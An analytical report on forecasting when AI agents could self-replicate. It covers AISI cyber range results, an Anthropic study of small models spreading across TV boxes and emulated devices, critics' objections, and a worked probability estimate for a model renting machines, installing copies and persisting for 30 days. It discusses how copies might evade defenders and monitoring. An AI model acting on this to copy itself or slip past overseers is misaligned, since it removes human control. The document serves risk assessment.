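### Newer models on a harder network

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 single challenges at least once but had an average success rate of 59% on complete attack scenarios. Part of this gap arises because the first figure includes any challenge solved in at least one attempt, while the second is an average over attempts. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 27% on the complete scenarios.

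AISI's later range, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones and no route deliberately planted for the attacker. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026 AISI announced that two models had solved it. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, not counting one that an infrastructure problem cut short, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

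Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but the increase over GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be chance. The end-to-end rate rose from zero to nearly 100% within one model generation. Linking the steps of an attack no longer stops the strongest models on this network.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. The models ran without their usual safeguards, and some of the network's protections were off. The range had automated protection on its machines but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, so the results don't show whether they could have completed that step. AISI plans to test future models from starting points both outside and inside the network.

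The lack of defenders matters most for judging whether a copy could survive. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who says the results provide no evidence that a model could "evade a capable security operations team". According to AISI, the earlier ranges lacked active defenders and didn't penalise models for setting off alerts, so they didn't test this either.

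### Completed steps and a failed whole

An agent can also complete every technical step and still fail at the whole task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, fixed problems on rented machines and did the rest of the engineering without human help. But the researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results and clearly rejected both attempts.

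The agents failed mainly through poor judgment. They dropped ambitious ideas after weak tests, didn't go back when an approach was failing, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. Reviewing their own work didn't solve this. In fifteen rounds of revision, the reviews never recommended accepting a paper, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the results. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with it. Poor judgment of this kind is probably a smaller obstacle to making one copy than to keeping it running for months.

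## From component scores to a dated forecast

A test result describes the model that took the test. To say when a later model will be able to replicate, a forecaster has to choose a measured quantity, extend its trend and decide what level would count as replication. Forecasters who start from the same results can reach dates many years apart because they extend different quantities.

### Which quantity to extend

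Suppose replication needs eight independent steps, and the pass rate of every step rises by ten percentage points a year.

| Year | Pass rate per step | End-to-end rate | Chance that ten complete runs all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 2% | 84% |
| 1 | 70% | 6% | 55% |
| 2 | 80% | 17% | 16% |
| 3 | 90% | 43% | 0.4% |

No step improves suddenly, but an evaluator who makes ten complete runs a year will probably see no successes in year 0 and about four in year 3. The jump depends on the steps failing independently. If the same runs failed at every step, the end-to-end rate would climb from 60% to 90%, as each step's rate does.

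Suppose a forecaster in year 1 wants to know when the end-to-end rate will reach 50%. A straight line through the end-to-end rates of 2% and 6% puts that date nearly eleven years away, while the component trend puts it just over two years away, when every step reaches 91.7%. A straight line through the log-odds of the end-to-end rates (the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate) gives almost the same date as the component trend. But ten runs a year are too few to distinguish 2% from 6%, so in practice the forecaster would need the component scores.

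Averages work badly when one necessary step lags behind. With seven steps at 90% and an eighth at 10%, the average is 80% but the end-to-end rate is 5%. If the eighth step gains ten points a year and the others stay the same, the end-to-end rate takes about four years to reach 25%, while the average rises to 85%. The forecaster should therefore extend the trend of the lagging step. If that step's score has always been zero, as with RepliBench's identity check, there is no trend to extend, and the forecaster needs another argument for when the obstacle will be overcome.

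A forecaster has to pick a success rate before turning a time horizon into a date. If an agent's horizon doubles every six months and its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the forecast date about 14 months later. Replication may be unusually hard or easy for a task of its length, which would also shift the date.

The end-to-end rate is the most direct quantity, but it may offer few useful data points. In experiments by Air and colleagues, it rose from 6% to 81% in nine months across three Claude models.

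### Sharp jumps and the choice of metric

Some researchers had reported similar jumps in certain abilities as language models grew larger. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, and only a fully correct answer counts, its score is about p⁵. As p rises from 60% to 90%, the score goes from 8% to 59%. With partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement looked much smoother.

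For replication, a jump in end-to-end success is real even if another measure improves smoothly, because a copy that is nine-tenths installed doesn't run. It is also much easier to find a smooth measure after a jump than to know beforehand which one will predict it.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of making this kind of prediction for agents. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training compute. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as an Elo rating (a score based on head-to-head comparisons judged by people), and then converted it into a benchmark score. The researchers backtested the methods on 38 language models, which means they made predictions for models whose results were already known.

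They then used release dates to predict Elo ratings, and Elo ratings to predict agents' scores. They forecast that at the beginning of 2026, ordinary agents with little elicitation would score 54% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and the best agents would score 87%. They warned that the forecast might be too low because it didn't account for recent gains from letting models use more compute while answering.

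The forecast for a single benchmark on a single date ranges from 54% to 87%, depending on how much effort goes into the agent. That 33-point gap widens when several steps must all succeed. Four independent steps would all succeed 9% of the time at 54% each, and 57% of the time at 87% each. A forecast about replication therefore has to specify the scaffold and the budget as well as the date.

### Anthropic's forecast of October 2026

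Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, made a dated forecast with a similar structure in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They asked whether a small model could spread across cheap household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. They reported that models with 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers in a model's weights) or fewer could already do many of the steps, but made mistakes when combining them. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2, and stronger models, completed a simplified version of the whole process. Zhou and Freeman wrote that if small models kept improving at their historical rate, they would match this level by the end of 2026, and small replicators might be possible "soon after".

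*AI学会「寄生繁殖」了，Anthropic 用 15台破电视盒子养活大模型*, a 2026 article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes four stages: finding a device, gaining control of it, setting up a model on it and spreading from there. Three of the experiments covered different parts of this process.

| Experiment | Who or what did the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a model on unfamiliar hardware | Qwen3.5-9B, a small model | Worked on 8 of 9 hardware types |
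| Run a 26-billion-parameter model on 15 TV boxes | The researchers | 0.39 tokens per second |
| Spread through a network of eight emulated devices | GLM-5.2, from a separate server | All eight devices in 4 of 5 trials, seven in the other |

Some of these details come from *Claude团队又搞事*, a report on the study by the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻. It also identifies the model copied in the network test as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. GLM-5.2 was therefore installing another model, as the Claude and GPT agents did in Air and colleagues' tests, and it never ran on the devices that received the copies. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), GLM-5.2 ran elsewhere because the emulated devices were too small for it.

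The date comes from comparing a limit on size with a requirement for ability:

1. A model has to be smaller than about 30 billion parameters to fit on a group of these devices.
2. GLM-5.2 is too large to fit, but it can complete the simplified test, so its general ability is enough for the task.
3. The forecast measures general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined score from the research organisation Epoch AI. Small models have been gaining 13.7 points a year on it.
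4. At that rate, small models reach GLM-5.2's score at about the end of 2026.

A trend of 13.7 points a year adds three points in the 80 days from 12 October to the end of the year. The forecast therefore implies that small models were only about three points short of the required level. With a gap that small, halving the growth rate would delay the date only to March 2027, and doubling it would bring the date forward only to late November.

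The required level matters much more. Each extra point moves the date by about 27 days, so if small models needed ten points more than GLM-5.2 has, the date would be about nine months later. They might also need fewer points than GLM-5.2 has, because it was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole cycle, and the requirement lies between its score and that of the best model that failed. Four complete successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 28% to 99%.

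The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a later result. METR estimated in November that since October 2025, Anthropic's own models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of the index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If small open models sped up by the same factor, they would close a three-point gap in about 42 days instead of 80, which would move the date by less than six weeks. That is a big assumption, since the estimate covers one company's models, some of them unreleased. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

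### From an index score to a working replicator

The weakest part of the inference is the step from a general score to a particular ability. Pimpale and colleagues could check their conversion from ratings to benchmark scores against many models, but the Anthropic forecast relies mainly on one open-weight model's position on the index. A small model might match GLM-5.2's score through strength in mathematics or coding exercises and still be worse at keeping track of a long installation. This possibility deserves a good deal of weight because small models already fail mainly when they combine steps.

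Qwen3.5-9B scored 8 out of 9 (89%) in one test of setting up a model, but its success rate in another started at only 45%. The results probably differ because the first counts hardware types and the second counts attempts. An agent that succeeds on 45% of attempts has about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts.

In that other test, each new instance of Qwen3.5-9B inherited the code, environment and short notes left by the previous one. Over six generations, the success rate rose to between 61% and 84% without any change to the model. Letting the small model ask Claude Opus 4.8 for help made no difference, apparently because it couldn't formulate useful questions. Retries can therefore improve the odds of success more than independent attempts would if an agent records why it failed, and a forecast based only on the trend in model scores could give too late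 a date.

Other conditions make the forecast date too early for real replication. The emulated devices required no login, so the result is an upper bound on real-world success, as Zhou and Freeman acknowledge in a passage quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). The researchers themselves split up the 26-billion-parameter model and installed it on the TV boxes. 爱范儿 notes that the study never showed the full cycle on real boxes. Each part of the cycle worked with a different model or with human help, so no single system had to complete every part.

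Slow setup could also give defenders time to interrupt copying. The study estimated that Qwen3.5-9B would take between 28 and 51 hours to set up one copy at the speed of a TV box. La Nouvelle Tribune gives a figure for how quickly defenders might act: when an internet provider quarantined infected customers, 92% of infections with the older malware Mirai were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% without notification. At a constant rate of removal, 92% in 14 days means an average survival of about five and a half days per device.

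A model spread over 15 boxes needs all of them, unless it keeps spares. If 15 different customers owned the boxes and each box was cleaned up independently at that rate, the model would lose its first box after about nine hours on average, before it could finish a single copy. If all 15 were in one home, a single quarantine would stop them together, but few homes have 15 TV boxes. A smaller model would need fewer boxes and last longer. These figures come from a different kind of malware and apply only once the provider has noticed the infection, so they are only a rough guide, but they show that a small model could match GLM-5.2's score on time and still be unable to sustain a population.

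News reports turned the projection into different dates. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if progress continued. 爱范儿 said a replicator that fits on household devices was one or two years away. The trend projects only a score for the end of 2026, and the study offers much less evidence about how much later a working replicator would follow.

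### What the critics dispute

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system project, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the researchers had engineered the setup to succeed. The Dispute Index reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

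Kurtzer is right that GLM-5.2 didn't replicate itself, at least if replication means that the agent runs on the machine it obtained. He is also right that we learn little about how often an agent could break into a device by testing it on one without a login. But small models couldn't complete the cycle even with these advantages, which is decent evidence that they couldn't replicate in October 2026. If a small model passes the same test next year, we will no longer have this evidence that small models can't replicate.

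A related objection is that monitoring could detect the copying. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared Palisade Research's test environments to "soft jelly" and pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be conspicuous. This objection is strong for large models in offices but weaker for a model of a few gigabytes on a home network with no security staff. Even there, an internet provider might notice a TV box that starts sending gigabytes of data.

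The forecast about scores therefore seems reasonable, but the warning about real devices depends mostly on obstacles that the experiments removed. Turning the study into a probability requires estimating how much those obstacles matter, and that estimate could be far too high or far too low.

### Multiplying too many doubts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a common way of reaching a very low probability. The forecaster lists many stages an outcome must pass through, gives each a modest probability and multiplies them. Yudkowsky's best-known example is Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump roughly even odds at each (0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%).

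Multiplying the pass rates for each stage is correct if each rate is conditional on passing the earlier stages, but people tend to supply numbers that are too low. They estimate each stage as if they knew nothing about the earlier ones, although an agent that has passed six stages is probably more capable than they thought. They are reluctant to write 98% even for a stage that is nearly certain. They also leave out alternative routes. If they estimate 80% for each of ten stages, the product is 11%, but if the correct conditional figure is 95%, the product is 60%.

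A simple way to check whether a forecast depends on how the stages are divided is to merge or split some of them and estimate again. If a forecaster gives "installs a working copy" an 80% chance, then splits it into "copies the files" and "starts the server" and gives each 80%, the combined probability falls to 64% without any new evidence.

The same problem affects forecasts of dates. Suppose four components each have a 50% chance of reaching the necessary level by the end of 2027. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 6% chance that all four will. But general progress drives all four, so they will tend to reach it at around the same time. If progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each component has a 90% chance of reaching the level in time when progress is fast and a 10% chance when it is slow, the chance that all four do is about 33%.

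### Reading an average as a probability

The opposite mistake is to treat an average component score, such as AISI's 60%, as the chance that a model can replicate. That chance also depends on the number of attempts, which even a correct end-to-end success rate leaves out. An agent that succeeds in 1% of attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 independent attempts, but will usually not succeed at all in ten.

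"The probability that a model can replicate" is incomplete until the forecaster says how often the model must succeed, in how many attempts, and under what conditions. The probability that such a claim is true depends on both the agent's success rate per attempt and the forecaster's uncertainty about that rate, and it can differ from the success rate by a factor of ten.

### A complete judgment

The following example is invented, but it includes every part that a stated forecast needs. It is the end of 2026, and an evaluator has tested the current version of an open-weight model. The claim is about the next version, due in late 2027:

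The agent will get 20 attempts on real services, starting with its own weights and $500. At least one attempt will produce a copy that answers requests and then runs for 30 days without human help.

The weights are available, so the evaluator treats that step as done. The agent must then obtain a machine AND install a working copy AND keep it running. It can obtain a machine by renting from a provider that checks identity OR from one that doesn't. Tests of the current version, each counting single attempts, gave these results:

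| Component | Successes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rent with an identity check | 2 of 40 | 5% |
| Rent without an identity check | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Install a working copy | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Keep a copy running for one day | 990 of 1,000 | 99% |

The agent obtains a machine between 50% and 55% of the time, depending on how the two routes overlap, or 52.5% if they are independent. Multiplying 52.5% by the 40% installation rate, the evaluator predicts a working copy in 21% of runs. Without assuming anything about how obtaining a machine and installing the copy are related, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. The evaluator narrows this range by judgment. Faults left over from renting might lower the installation rate to 25%, or the runs that got through renting might be in easier environments, where the installation rate is 50%. These two rates give a range of 13% to 26%.

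The evaluator checks the prediction against complete runs. The current version made a working copy in 5 of 40 runs, or 12.5%, with a 95% interval of 4% to 27%. This is compatible with the prediction but near the bottom of its range, so the evaluator lowers the estimate to 14%, with a range of 8% to 22%.

To last 30 days, a copy must complete 30 daily jobs in a row. If it has a 99% chance of completing each job, it has a 74% chance of completing all of them (0.99³⁰). The evaluator uses this figure for the next version too, which may be pessimistic.

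To date the forecast, the evaluator needs a trend. The previous version had made a working copy in 1 of 40 runs, so the odds of success rose by a factor of 5.6 in a year. One success is a very weak basis for a trend, and the odds on the component tests only doubled. The evaluator therefore considers increases in the odds from a doubling to another factor of 5.6. Applying these to the range of 8% to 22%, the evaluator forecasts that the next version will make a working copy in 15% to 60% of test runs, with a central estimate of 35%.

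Success would be harder on real services because providers look for fraud, and somebody may notice the copy and shut it down. O'Reilly's objection supports a large reduction but does not establish its size. The evaluator guesses that the real success rate would be between one-twentieth and one-half of the rate in tests.

| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy in a test run | 15% | 35% | 60% |
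| Copy also lasts 30 days | 11% | 26% | 44% |
| Real rate as a share of the test rate | 1/20 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Success per real attempt | 0.6% | 4.3% | 22% |
| At least one success in 20 attempts | 11% | 59% | 99% |
| Weight | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The weighted average of the chances of at least one success is 57%. The evaluator averages over cases because all 20 attempts share the same unknown success rate. The evaluator also estimates a one-in-three chance that the tests missed an obstacle that would stop every attempt, such as a form of payment the agent can't obtain. This lowers the probability to 38%. If the chance of such an obstacle were one in six, the probability would be 47%, and if it were one in two, 28%. Different weights for the three cases could change the result by a similar amount, so the evaluator reports a probability of about 40%, with a reasonable range of 25% to 50%.

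The four component scores average 49%, which is close only by coincidence. If the claim allowed only one attempt, the same calculation would give about 5%, but the average would still be 49%.

The forecast should also state what would change it. If the new version failed in ten trial attempts on real services, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 further attempts would fall to about 22%, partly because a shared obstacle would look more likely. At least one success in those ten would rule out such an obstacle and raise the chance to about 79%. If the agent passed the identity check 90% of the time, it would obtain a machine in 95% of attempts instead of 52.5%. If every provider introduced an identity check and the agent didn't improve at passing one, it would obtain a machine in 5% of attempts, and its success rate per attempt would drop to about a tenth of its current level.
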